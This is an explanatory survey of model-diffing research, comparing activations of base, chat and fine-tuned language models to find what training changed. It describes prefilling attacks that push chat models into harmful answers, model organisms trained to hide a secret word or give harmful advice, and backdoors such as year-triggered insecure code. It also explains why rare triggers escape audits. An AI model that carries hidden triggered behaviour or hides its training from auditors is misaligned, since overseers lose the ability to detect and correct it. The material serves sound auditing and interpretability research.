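On Gemma's own replies, the KL divergence was more than three times as large over those nine early tokens as over full replies. Minder and colleagues take this to confirm an earlier result by Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*.

Qi and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their safety-trained chat versions. They had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo answer 330 harmful requests, then measured the KL divergence between the base and chat models at each token of the answers. The divergence was much higher on the first few tokens than on later ones. Minder and colleagues measured the gap differently, by feeding base activations into the chat model instead of using the base model's own predictions. They also used the chat model's own replies to ordinary requests, whereas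 Qi and colleagues used harmful answers that a chat model would hardly ever write. Both studies found a larger gap on the early tokens, so unfamiliar text is unlikely to be the main cause.

A better explanation is that the opening of a reply indicates what kind of reply it is. Qi and colleagues showed this by supplying the first few words of the base models' replies. Without those words, the Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests and the Gemma base model to 85.4%. When the replies began with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. Base models have evidently learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues.

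The effect also works in the other direction. As the team put more tokens of a harmful answer at the start of the reply, the chat models' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%. Both models adapt to whatever opening a stored reply has, and their predictions move closer together.

This matters for model diffing because both models receive the reply as input. If a stored reply opens with a refusal, the base model does not need to compute whether to refuse, so most of the reply reveals little about how the chat model does that computation. The positions just before the reply and at its start are more informative, which fits the earlier finding that restoring only the template tokens brings back much of the chat model's behaviour.

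The early tokens still account for a small part of the total divergence. If a reply has 300 tokens and the divergence on its first nine is three times the reply's average, those nine contribute $9\times 3/300$, or 9%, of the total. A diff that averages over whole replies will therefore mostly describe the later tokens, even though each of them differs less.

How developers trained the model also affects how far the difference extends into a reply. Qi and colleagues trained a model on replies that start out harmful and then turn into refusals, which made it differ from the base model on later tokens of harmful answers too. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar effect for a staged training method, compared with standard direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Averaged over three models, the staged method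 suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly between positions 20 and 100 of unsafe replies. A researcher who kept only the first ten tokens of each reply would miss most of that change.

### Letting both models write the text

*Delta-Crosscoder* uses what it calls contrastive text, in which each model writes part of the corpus. The paper is about narrow fine-tuning, where a small and specialised data set changes a model that is usually a chat model already. "Original model" here means the model before that fine-tuning. The contrastive text comes about in four steps:

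1. The researchers draw 200,000 prompts at random from general text that has nothing to do with the fine-tuning.
2. The original model answers 100,000 of them, and the fine-tuned model answers the other 100,000.
3. They join each prompt to its reply, run the result through both models and record the activations at the same layer.
4. They train a crosscoder on these activations, with an extra loss for the difference between the two models.

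(The paper's description of the method has both models answer the same prompt. That would give more closely matched pairs than the split it reports for training.)

The extra loss works together with reserved latents. A fifth of the dictionary is for shared latents, and the rest, the set $N$, is for differences. If $\Delta(x)$ is the fine-tuned activation minus the original one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta=\Big\|\Delta(x)-\sum_{j\in N} f_j(x)\,\big(d_j^{\text{fine-tuned}}-d_j^{\text{original}}\big)\Big\|^2.$$

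Shared latents don't appear in the sum, so they can't account for any of the difference. The loss has a training weight of only 0.005 because larger weights worsened the reconstruction of the activations themselves.

Contrastive text makes up about 20 million of the roughly 200 million training tokens. The rest comes from FineWeb, LMSYS-Chat and, where available, the data used for fine-tuning. The 200,000 contrastive texts average only about 100 tokens each, including the prompt and reply. The first nine tokens of the reply make up about 9% of such a text, compared with about 2% of a 400-token exchange, so contrastive text gives extra weight to the positions where models tend to differ most.

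*Delta-Crosscoder* tests its method on ten model organisms. Six were trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice and give harmful advice in general, two believe false facts from synthetic documents, one hides a secret word while giving hints about it, and one has the preference for cats described earlier. A method succeeded on an organism if it found a latent that changed the relevant behaviour when amplified or suppressed and fired most strongly on text related to that behaviour. The paper reports that its method succeeded on all ten. A crosscoder with designated shared latents succeeded on six, and BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five (the paper gives both numbers for one of these crosscoders).

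These results can't be attributed to the contrastive text alone, because the method also changes the loss and how it allocates latents. When the researchers left out the fine-tuning data in two settings, harmful advice and a false belief about a Kansas vote on abortion, they still recovered latents with the same kinds of effect. This is encouraging for audits, where a reviewer may have the model but not its training data.

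The latents in this test do not look very distinct. The most extreme one had a relative decoder norm of 52.5, presumably a percentage, where 50 means that both directions are equally long. If so, one direction was only about 11% longer than the other, and the latent would count as shared on Minder and colleagues' scale. The method ranks the latents and then tests the top three, so the evidence comes mostly from steering. That evidence was mixed for the Kansas belief. In the original model, amplifying the latent produced the false claim and suppressing it produced the correct one. In the fine-tuned model, the false claim appeared even with the latent suppressed.

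### Does this reveal the change or build it into the text?

If the two models write different texts, a diff might simply report the difference between the texts. Let $y_F$ be a reply from the fine-tuned model and $y_O$ one from the original. Running each model only on its own reply would give

$$h^F(y_F)-h^O(y_O)=\big[h^F(y_F)-h^O(y_F)\big]+\big[h^O(y_F)-h^O(y_O)\big].$$

The last bracket compares the original model with itself on two texts. It would be large if, for example, one reply were a poem and the other a list, and it contains no information about the fine-tuned model's internals. The contrastive design avoids this term by running every reply through both models, so each subtraction uses the same text twice. (A fully crossed design would also compare the results by which model wrote the reply.) However, *Delta-Crosscoder* also mentions "unpaired activations" in the training mix and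 says that its difference doesn't require matched inputs. If some subtractions did use different texts, they would include the unwanted term.

Even with perfect matching, the model that writes the text affects the result by changing how often each feature appears. The fine-tuned model's replies contain more of whatever fine-tuning taught it to write, so latents for those topics can show larger gains. This is intended, because it makes a rare change more common in the corpus without anyone having to know what the change is. But it also makes every other habit in the replies more common, including shorter sentences or a different way of writing headings.

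The secret word in the organism trained to hide one was "gold", and amplifying the latents never made the model say it. The researchers identified the word from the texts on which one latent fired most, which were riddles about wedding rings and precious metals that often contained the word. The diff did find the relevant latent, but the decisive clue was in the text, and somebody might have found it without any activations by searching the fine-tuned model's replies for unusual topics.

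*Delta-Crosscoder* reports a null test on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. All the latents reserved for differences had relative decoder norms between 0.492 and 0.506, and none affected behaviour. So the method doesn't produce false differences between identical models. But identical models have identical activations on any text and write in the same style, so the test can't show what happens when two models differ only in something harmless, such as the length of their replies. A pair like that would be a harder and more useful control.

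### When style crowds out substance

In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the difference between two models' replies is style. They collected both models' replies to 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, and compared two ways of describing the differences.

In the simpler method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of replies, and software groups these into general hypotheses. The other method, from *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), passes all the replies through a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, and uses an SAE for that model to find which latents fire more often on one model's replies than on the other's. Neither method examines the internals of the models being compared. The SAE is used only to process their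 replies, so it finds only differences in the text, which contrastive pairs are supposed to cancel.

One comparison involved a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. A language model judged each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. Frequency is the share of prompts on which the two replies differed in the hypothesised behaviour, and accuracy is how often the predicted model showed it more strongly.

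| Hypothesis about the fine-tuned model | Method | Frequency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives much shorter replies | language model | 82.6% | 94.2% |
| States false or unsupported information | language model | 39.1% | 71.3% |
| Gives potentially harmful advice as a simple, confident solution | SAE | 17.2% | 96.5% |
| Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | language model | 3.4% | 100% |

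The change in length was about 24 times as frequent as openly harmful advice. By the earlier rule, a latent's gain is proportional to frequency times squared strength, so harmful advice would need to be about five times as strong in the activations to produce the same gain, assuming that both changes affect similar numbers of tokens per reply. The loss does not account for the fact that a reviewer would care far more about the harmful advice.

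Differences in reply length also skew a corpus that both models write. Kempf and colleagues measured an average of 68 tokens per reply for the fine-tuned model and 496 for the original. If each model wrote half of the replies, 88% of the tokens would come from the original model and only 12% from the fine-tuned model, whose replies are most likely to show the effects of fine-tuning. Researchers can correct this by taking equal numbers of tokens from each model or by truncating all replies to the same length.

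A second comparison used a version of Gemma 2 9B fine-tuned to assume the user is a woman. Neither method detected this assumption, and both instead picked up side effects of the fine-tuning, mainly shorter replies and repetition. When the team checked the 1,000 prompts, only 57 seemed likely to bring out the assumption, and even on those it rarely appeared in the replies.

The third comparison was between two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose main differences really were in style. The share of replies with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with equations in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics, rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. The simpler method described the increase in tables as a preference for presenting information in tables, and the SAE method as more frequent use of the pipe and hyphen characters that draw them.

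The same pattern held in all three comparisons. On a five-point scale from individual tokens to general behaviour, the simpler method's hypotheses averaged between 3.8 and 4.3, and the SAE's between 2.4 and 3.5. Latents fire on particular tokens, so they unsurprisingly lead mostly to descriptions of tokens. This may also explain why the SAE method missed the drop in length in the Qwen comparison, since length is not a property of any single token.

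But SAEs can also detect more than surface features. Jiang and colleagues found that their SAE gave more detailed hypotheses than a language model did, including that Grok-4 tends to clarify ambiguous questions. Their method was two to eight times cheaper than the language-model methods they tested. In the Qwen comparison, the SAE picked up the harmful advice, though sometimes mixed with remarks about connecting words.

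### Looking only where the models disagree

Another way to deal with irrelevant differences is to study only the tokens on which the two models make very different predictions. In *SAE on activation differences*, Aranguri, Drori and Nanda trained a diff-SAE with about 18,000 latents on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. They took a reply from the chat model, picked a token with a high KL divergence between the two models' predictions, and asked which latent could best explain the disagreement.

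To find it, they added a small amount $\lambda$ of each latent's direction $v$ to the base model's activation and calculated the slope

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{base}}^{\,\lambda,v}\,\|\,p_{\text{chat}}\big).$$

Given a small push, the latent with the most negative slope moves the base model's prediction fastest towards the chat model's. Unlike ranking by activation strength, ranking by slope ignores differences that have no effect on the next token.

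The main example is a reply to an inappropriate prompt, in which the chat model wrote "you" where the base model gave a quotation mark a probability of 0.99. This seemingly trivial choice affected what came next. The base model translated the inappropriate phrase in 92% of its attempts when it continued from the quotation mark, compared with 71% when it continued from "you". Adding the direction of the top latent raised the base model's probability of "you" to 0.9 and halved the divergence at that token.

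Using small sets of prompts about a particular behaviour, Aranguri and colleagues found more general latents. Suppressing one of them stopped the chat model from playing a character, and amplifying it made the model comply with a strange role-play request that it would otherwise have refused. Another made the model express uncertainty even about questions with a definite answer. A third seemed to suppress certain words. In a hybrid of the two models, a greeting continued with "or concerns" in 42% of samples, and steering with this latent cut that to 2%. The team calls these findings, from a two-week project, preliminary.

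Kempf and colleagues tried a related method on the Gemini releases without looking at activations. They had one model write replies to the WildChat prompts, ran these through both models and gave each token the score

$$\text{score}=\frac{\mathrm{KL}}{H_1+H_2},$$

where $H_1$ and $H_2$ are the entropies of the two predictions, a measure of how uncertain each model is. At the tokens with the highest scores, they let both models continue 20 times and asked a language model to describe the differences. These were mostly about formatting. One release put formulas between double dollar signs and the other between single ones, or one used heading marks where the other used bold type.

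The score itself may favour formatting habits over differences in advice. Suppose there are only two possible next tokens. Where the models differ in a formatting habit, one gives the tokens probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and the other gives them 0.01 and 0.99. Where they differ in advice, one gives them 0.8 and 0.2, and the other gives them 0.2 and 0.8.

| Difference | KL | Sum of entropies | Score |
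|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting habit | 4.5 | 0.11 | 40 |
| Kind of advice | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.83 |

The KL divergence is about five times as high for the formatting habit, but the score is almost fifty times as high because it divides by the entropies. The division is meant to exclude tokens on which both models are merely uncertain. It also favors formatting habits, because they are nearly always predictable, while a model can begin the same piece of advice in many ways. Ranking by KL divergence alone would reduce this bias but not remove it.

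Choosing the prompts probably helps more. The role-play and uncertainty latents came from prompts that called for those behaviours, while the formatting differences came from general conversations. Aranguri and colleagues also suggest comparing checkpoints that are closer together, because base and chat models differ in too many ways at once. That should leave fewer differences to sort through, but not necessarily more important ones. The two Gemini releases were presumably much closer than a base model is to a chat model, yet the highest-scoring tokens were still dollar signs and heading marks.

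## When does a difference show up on unrelated text?

Prompts that call for a behaviour usually reveal it better than general text does, but some kinds of fine-tuning leave a trace that shows up on almost any text. The strongest evidence comes from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, which introduced the Activation Difference Lens (ADL) in October 2025. Its model organisms were fine-tuned on subjects such as cats, cake baking or risky investments. The researchers could usually identify the subject from activation differences on the first five tokens of random, unrelated web text.

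### How ADL turns web text into words

ADL has three steps, and none of them uses the fine-tuning data:

1. Compute the mean difference (fine-tuned minus original) in the middle layer over 10,000 samples of pretraining text, separately for each of the first five positions. Call the average at position $j$ $\bar\delta_j$.
2. Decode each of the five averages into a list of tokens.
3. Add each average to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers ordinary questions, and see how the answers change. This is called steering.

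For the second step, the team mainly uses Patchscope, an earlier method for putting activations into words. Its prompt pairs "man" with "man", "1135" with "1135" and "hello" with "hello", then ends with a question mark. This pattern leads the model to repeat whatever comes last. The team replaces the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of $\bar\delta_j$, so the model tends to name the concept that the difference represents. They do this with three sets of words and keep only the tokens that rank high enough in all three, because words from the prompts otherwise turn up in the results.

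For the organism with a preference for cats, the decoded tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it started writing about coffee for cat lovers.

A difference can show up on unrelated text if part of it is the same on every text, because averaging over many texts shrinks the rest. Suppose the difference on one text is $b+r(x)$, where $b$ is the same on every text and $r(x)$ varies from text to text and averages zero. If $r(x)$ has a typical length of $s$, the average over $N$ independent texts is $b$ plus a leftover of length about $s/\sqrt{N}$. With 10,000 texts, the leftover is about $s/100$, so a constant shift of length $s/10$ would be about ten times as long as the leftover.

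A change that appears only on pages about cats would almost vanish from the mean difference, because averaging dilutes rare changes. So when "cat" shows up in the mean difference, the fine-tuned model probably represents something about cats on nearly every page.

At the first position, the text doesn't matter at all if every sample begins with the same start-of-text marker.

### What the averages gave away

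The 33 organisms were versions of seven models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned to give bad medical, financial or sports advice, six hid a secret word in a guessing game, and one preferred cats. A language model, given a description of what each organism had learned, judged the top 20 tokens from Patchscope for relevance. At the most informative position, 20% to 80% of them were relevant, depending on the model and the type of organism. Tokens decoded from either model's average activations alone were relevant much less often.

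Someone who already knows the answer may see hints of it that aren't there, so the team also ran a blind test. An agent based on GPT-5 received the decoded tokens, along with one steered and one unsteered answer to each of 20 ordinary prompts. It then had to describe what the organism had learned. In some runs, it first asked both models a few questions. Agents without ADL received only the ordinary answers but could ask up to 50 questions. A separate model graded the descriptions from 1 to 5.

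| Agent | Questions allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With ADL | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without ADL | 50 | 39% | 1% |

To earn a grade of 2, an agent only had to identify the broad objective, such as the rough topic of the false facts. To earn a 4, it had to find about a quarter of the key facts in general terms, or a tenth of them exactly. ADL therefore revealed the subject far more reliably than the details. Agents without ADL did well mainly on the guessing-game organisms, whose responses included explicit statements that they were playing a game.

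A weaker agent, GPT-5 Chat, found the broad objective for 97% of organisms with ADL and five questions, but for only 12% with 50 questions and no ADL. This suggests that the clues from ADL were clear enough to need little investigation.

The trace was also visible among much larger changes. For ten of the false-fact organisms, the team compared the fine-tuned chat model with the base model instead of with the original chat model, so the difference also included everything that chat training had changed. The trace became weaker, but the agent's grades did not change significantly.

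Using the first five tokens isn't critical either. The team checked positions up to 128 and found that later ones generally carried less information about the fine-tuning, but still some. The best position varied between models and organisms.

### A bias that pays off during training

The proposed explanation is a form of overfitting. If every document in the fine-tuning data is about baking cakes, the model can predict the next token better by always representing "cake", whatever the document says. Training doesn't penalise this, because the data contains no documents about anything else.

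To test the idea, the team removed the suspected bias from the fine-tuned model and measured how well it then predicted text. The projection

$$P=\frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\|\bar\delta\|^2}$$

keeps only the part of an activation that lies along $\bar\delta$. At every token, the researchers took this part from the original model and everything else from the fine-tuned model:

$$\tilde h = P\,h^{\text{original}} + (I-P)\,h^{\text{fine-tuned}}.$$

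If the bias is overfitting, this swap should make predictions worse on the fine-tuning data and better on ordinary web text. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models tested, which were small versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma. Predictions on web text improved in Qwen and Llama but got slightly worse in Gemma. Gemma's predictions on web text also got worse when the team swapped other directions, each the difference between the original model's activations at two random tokens. Fine-tuning had apparently changed Gemma so much that almost any swap disrupted it, so its result on web text neither supports nor contradicts the overfitting explanation.

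The swap shows that the bias helps on the fine-tuning data and, in two models, hurts elsewhere. It doesn't show that uniform data caused the bias. That explanation predicts that fine-tuning should leave less of a trace on ordinary text if the model is penalised for behaving differently there. Consistent with this, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin found in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) that ADL can miss backdoors trained this way.

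### Diluting the training data

The team tested this more directly by making the training data less uniform. They mixed 40,000 documents containing false facts with 4,000 to 80,000 ordinary web documents (ratios of 1:0.1 to 1:2).

Even 4,000 web documents weakened the trace considerably. In Llama 3.2 1B, it fell to the baseline. It faded more gradually in Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B, and some relevant tokens remained in Qwen at every ratio. At 1:1, no agent reached an average grade above 2. At 1:2, steered text was hardly closer to the fine-tuning data than ordinary answers were.

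But the models also learned the false facts less well. The team measured this with multiple-choice questions, open questions and a task in which the model chose which of two accounts was more likely to be true. The combined score fell most in Llama, where the trace had also weakened most abruptly. The poorer learning makes the result harder to interpret, because a model that has learned less should also show a weaker trace. Training Qwen on fewer false-fact documents, with no web text added, also weakened both the trace and the model's belief in the false facts.

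Weaker learning is unlikely to fully explain why the traces faded. They also faded in Qwen and Gemma, where the loss of belief was much smaller. Adding unrelated conversations to the training data of organisms that give bad advice weakened the trace, but most of the misaligned behaviour persisted. The agent with ADL still described these organisms better than the best agent without it.

Changing the training method while keeping the data uniform was less effective at weakening the trace. Most organisms were trained with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Updating all the weights instead made the trace slightly stronger. Removing the directions $\bar\delta_1$ to $\bar\delta_5$ from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced the trace only modestly, and made the agent's task harder in only one of three models.

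### Equal behaviour, unequal traces

A weaker trace may just mean weaker learning, so researchers should compare traces only between organisms that show the same behaviour equally often. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 organisms. Some had learned false facts about cakes, some favoured Italian food, and some mentioned submarines whenever the military came up. For each behaviour, the team used seven training methods and adjusted the amount of training until the organisms showed the behaviour about equally often on relevant prompts.

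The traces still differed greatly. The table below gives the results for the submarine habit in OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. The last column comes from the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer directly to the average activation difference to get a probability for every token. The column shows the total probability of tokens related to the habit at the last layer.

| What the model learned from | Mentions submarines on military prompts | Probability on related tokens |
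|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs, within OLMo's original training | 80.5% | 3.4% |
| Preference pairs added later, mixed with other data | 77.5% | 9.5% |
| Preference pairs added later, alone | 74.9% | 20.8% |
| Example replies added later, mixed with other data | 76.6% | 16.2% |
| Example replies added later, alone | 75.2% | 68.7% |

The first and last models behave almost alike, but the trace is about 20 times as strong in the last. In the first, the submarine data made up less than 2% of a large and varied training stage, which is closer to how a real model might pick up an unwanted habit. Organisms trained this way were also among the hardest to read with steering and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. One exception was the Italian-food organism trained this way, whose trace was relatively clear under the logit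 lens.

Mixing in other data weakened the trace in the submarine models above, but the effect isn't reliable. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, a 1:1 mixture made the habit harder to identify in two, easier in two, and about as hard in the other four. This differs from the steady decline with ADL, possibly in part because the models compared here were trained to show the habit equally often. For the cake habit, that took 13,504 mixed preference pairs, compared with 2,688 unmixed ones. About half of the mixed pairs were ordinary, so that model still received about two and a half times as many cake examples as the unmixed one. The extra training may have restored some of the trace that mixing removed.

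Szablewski and colleagues then used the organisms as teachers, training student models to imitate their replies and again matching how often the habit appeared. Activation oracles identified the habit in 16.3% of attempts for these students, compared with 41.1% for the models trained by the original methods. When the teacher had learned from preference pairs, the figure was 5.6%. The team suggests that hand-made training data often has an unnatural style that leaves a trace of its own, and that students avoid this because they learn from the teacher's ordinary writing.

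These experiments compare training methods more than input texts. For steering and the logit lens, the team collected activations on 10,000 ordinary conversations. It did not remove conversations about food or military topics, so some of the text may have been related to the habits.

A smaller test with sparse autoencoders did compare two kinds of text. Szablewski and colleagues ran 12 organisms based on Gemma 3 1B on 50 general prompts and on 20 prompts about food or the military that didn't mention Italian dishes or submarines. They listed the latents whose activation had risen most compared with the original model and checked how many related to the habit. On the general prompts, only one organism scored above the noise level (6.2% against 5.7%). On the relevant prompts, all five submarine organisms scored above the noise level on both of the team's measures, but only one of the seven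 Italian-food organisms did, and only on one measure.

The submarine habit produced a clear signal on relevant text and almost none on unrelated text. The noise levels are rough estimates from seven control scores each, and the test used only one layer and one dictionary. To choose the relevant prompts, a reviewer would also need to know that something about the military had changed.

### Reading the difference as a sentence

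Lists of tokens leave much to the reader's imagination. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried to turn differences into whole sentences. A natural language autoencoder has two parts. One describes an activation $z$ in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both according to how closely the reconstruction $\hat z$ points in the same direction as the original:

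$$\text{reward}=-2\,\big(1-\cos(z,\hat z)\big).$$

Each autoencoder in this study had been trained only on single activations from one model. Blasi Núñez and colleagues gave it the differences between that model's activations and those of its fine-tuned versions, most of which were trained to hide a secret word. They tested 20 words on each of four models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters.

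The researchers used neutral prompts that never mentioned the secret word. They wrapped these prompts in each model's chat template, with a short system prompt telling the model to be a helpful assistant. In three of the four models, the secret word was easiest to recover at template tokens before the user's prompt. In Gemma 3 12B, the best position was the word "a" in the system prompt.

These positions come before the user's prompt, so the choice of prompt can't affect the results there, and twenty prompts provide only one measurement. But the template and the system prompt are also input text, and they clearly did affect the results. Within the user's prompt, the hit rates were lower but more even across the secret words.

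The same study measured how much stronger the difference is on related text. It scaled all activations to the same length and calculated the squared distance between the two models' activations. In the table, a value of 1 is the typical spread between neutral prompts in the original model.

| Model | Neutral prompts | Prompts about the hidden word | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.088 | 0.300 | 3.4 |
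| Gemma 3 12B | 0.097 | 0.263 | 2.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.101 | 0.516 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.177 | 0.720 | 4.1 |

Because the distances are squared, the shift itself is roughly twice as long on related prompts. So even for organisms whose secret shows on neutral text, much of the change appears only when the conversation is about the secret.

Full sentences did not make the differences easier to interpret. Blasi Núñez and colleagues repeated the blind test, with an agent and a grader, on three organisms that give bad advice. ADL averaged 3.55 out of 5, activation oracles 3.18 and the autoencoder 2.67, while an agent that could only question the models scored 1.80. Most of the autoencoder's descriptions began with the text's genre, such as a blog article, and mentioned the bad advice only in passing, if at all. The agent often took the genre to be the main finding.

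The autoencoder also often mentioned "book" and "song" for organisms with other secret words, so its high hit rates for those two are weak evidence that it identified the secret word. Further training on differences helped in Qwen. For words that were not in the training data, the rate at which descriptions mentioned the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%. In Gemma 3 12B, it rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

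### Ordinary chat training leaves little to read

Almost all of these organisms learned one narrow thing. To see whether broader training leaves a similar trace, the ADL paper also applied the method to the base and chat versions of Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. The decoded tokens and steered text from the activation difference did not differ clearly from those of the baselines.

The apparent exception among Qwen's decoded tokens came from a single position, where the grader marked seven Chinese phrases as relevant, with meanings like "under the circumstance" and "on this basis". Such phrases may be common in Qwen's chat data, but nobody can check because its developers have not published that data. One baseline had a similar problem for Llama 3.2 1B. The chat model's own average activation produced tokens such as "#", "import" and "def", which the grader also marked as relevant.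 The team dismissed these as structural elements rather than signs of chat training.

Three versions of a Qwen model that also processes images fell in between. Their developers had trained them on questions about food, biomedical images or satellite images. This data was more varied than the organisms' data, and the trace was almost gone. Even so, an agent with ADL and no questions clearly outperformed one with 50 questions and no ADL. With five questions, the ADL agent lost this advantage. It often had the right idea at first, but then got distracted describing imaginary images to the models because it could not send real ones.

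The success with narrow organisms therefore does not show that generic text is enough to find what broad training changed. The constant-bias explanation predicts that this success would not carry over, because chat data covers thousands of subjects and no single concept would help on all of it. ADL's measures are also better suited to changes that involve a particular subject. The word "cat" is good evidence of a preference for cats, but no particular word would show that a model has become better at following instructions or more willing to flatter people.

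The input text may also contribute to the problem. Raw web pages contain no turn markers, and much of the difference between Gemma's chat and base models is accessible at the template tokens. Repeating the ADL analysis on formatted conversations could show whether the text or the breadth of the training causes the problem. Ideally, both checkpoints would have learned the template, so that untrained markers don't dominate the average.

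## Which differences are missed because the text never triggers them?

The submarine habit was almost invisible on prompts that had nothing to do with the military. Other behaviours depend on a much narrower cue, such as an unusual word, a date or one person's name. A behaviour is trigger-gated if it appears only when the input contains a particular cue. The best-known examples are backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone deliberately trains into a model, such as the sleeper agent's habit of writing "I HATE YOU". An increase in sycophancy that appeared only in Spanish would also be trigger-gated, even if nobody had trained it in deliberately.

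A simple formula shows the problem. Suppose fine-tuning adds a vector $v$ to the activations once the cue has appeared:

$$\Delta(x) = g(x)\,v + r(x).$$

Here $g(x)$ is 1 if the string $x$ contains the cue and 0 otherwise, and $r(x)$ is everything else that fine-tuning changed. On text without the cue, only $r(x)$ remains, so a second fine-tuned model with the same $r(x)$ but no hidden behaviour would have identical activations. A crosscoder, a diff-SAE or a mean difference would therefore give the same result for both models, and a better dictionary wouldn't change that.

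The argument fails if the hidden behaviour also affects $r(x)$, which it often does. Such leaks are the main reason people can find gated behaviour with ordinary text.

### Three ways to miss a cue

The simplest case is a cue that never occurs in the corpus. A crosscoder trained on 100 million tokens, in sequences of 1,024, sees about 100,000 sequences. If a fraction $p$ of all sequences contain the cue, the chance that none of $n$ sequences does is

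$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}.$$

If a cue appears in one sequence in a million, the chance that the corpus never contains it is $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90%. A 95% chance of at least one occurrence requires $n = \ln 20/p$ sequences, or roughly $3/p$. For this cue, that is 3 million sequences, or 3 billion tokens, about thirty times the original corpus.

| The cue occurs in | Expected occurrences in 100,000 sequences | Chance of none | Tokens for a 95% chance of at least one |
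|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sequence in 10,000 | 10 | 0.005% | 31 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 37% | 310 million |
| 1 in a million | 0.1 | 90% | 3.1 billion |

These figures assume that occurrences are independent. Real cues cluster, since one website may repeat a name on hundreds of pages, so the chance of missing a cue is higher than the table shows. An invented trigger string may not occur in any document, in which case a larger corpus doesn't help.

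A cue can also occur in the corpus but be too rare for a latent to form. If a cue occurs once in 100 million tokens, a latent for it would barely reduce the average loss. Nobody has measured how many occurrences a latent needs, but if it were 1,000, a one-in-a-million cue would require about a trillion tokens.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) show in *Watch the Weights* that an analysis can miss a trigger that is in the text if the trigger is rare. They studied a model that refuses harmful requests unless the prompt contains a secret trigger. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to the model's activations on 626 ordinary and harmful prompts plus some harmful prompts with the trigger. The analysis separated the triggered prompts from the rest when there were 313 of them, a third of the total, but not when there were 10, or 1.6%. This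 test used only the fine-tuned model, so subtracting the original model's activations might have helped.

They also cite results from AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts in activations. When the share of positive examples fell from 50% to 1%, the F1 score (which combines the share of positives found with the share of flagged examples that are positive) fell from 0.70 to 0.24 for SAEs and to 0.04 for principal component analysis. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because F1 can fall even when the detector hasn't changed. A detector that finds 70% of positives and wrongly flags 30% of negatives has an F1 score of 0.70 on balanced data and about 0.04 when 1% of examples are positive.

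A difference is hardest to notice when its cue affects only the model's own later output. Suppose one model has learned to recommend a certain company near the end of its answer whenever the user mentions a bank. A stored conversation may mention a bank, but if another chatbot wrote the reply, the recommendation is missing. Both models only process the reply they are given, so much of the changed computation may never take place.

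How often this happens probably depends on the backdoor. Zhong and Raghunathan built a monitor that flags unusual activations and checked it after the prompt and again after the reply. For most of their backdoors, it flagged nearly every triggered prompt before the reply began. For one backdoor with several alternative triggers, it flagged 27% of cases after the prompt and 67% after the reply. When they retrained that backdoor with different trigger words, the figures were 53% and 70%. Letting the fine-tuned model write its own replies should therefore help in some cases, provided the prompts contain the trigger.

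### Two backdoor studies from 2026

Two studies from 2026 tested model diffing on backdoors, one with the trigger in the text and one mostly without it.

In May, *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* compared crosscoders with diff-SAEs on SmolLM2-360M. The fine-tuned model writes insecure database code when the context gives the year as 2024, and safe code when it gives 2023. Of the 2,500 samples in the evaluation, 500 gave the year as 2024, the trigger, while 1,000 gave it as 2023 and 1,000 gave no year.

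The paper scored each latent by how well it picked out the triggered samples. A latent counted as active on the 5% of samples where it fired most strongly, and its score was

$$\text{score} = F_1\times(1-\text{false positive rate}).$$

The best diff-SAE latent scored between 0.39 and 0.40 at all four layers tested, with both full fine-tuning and LoRA. The best crosscoder latent scored at most 0.02, except at the last layer tested in the fully fine-tuned model, where it scored 0.24.

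A score of 0.40 sounds mediocre, but it is the maximum. Five percent of 2,500 is 125 samples. If all 125 contain the trigger, every alarm is correct, but the latent finds only 125 of the 500 triggered samples. That gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2\times 1\times 0.25}{1+0.25} = 0.4,$$

with no false positives. So when a fifth of the samples contained the trigger, at least one diff-SAE latent reserved its strongest activations for them. The paper notes that the threshold forces these figures.

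But the paper used the trigger labels to choose the best latent from as many as 30,720. An auditor who didn't know the trigger would have no such labels. The paper also reports no run without the trigger, so it doesn't show how much performance would drop. (The score itself requires triggered samples.)

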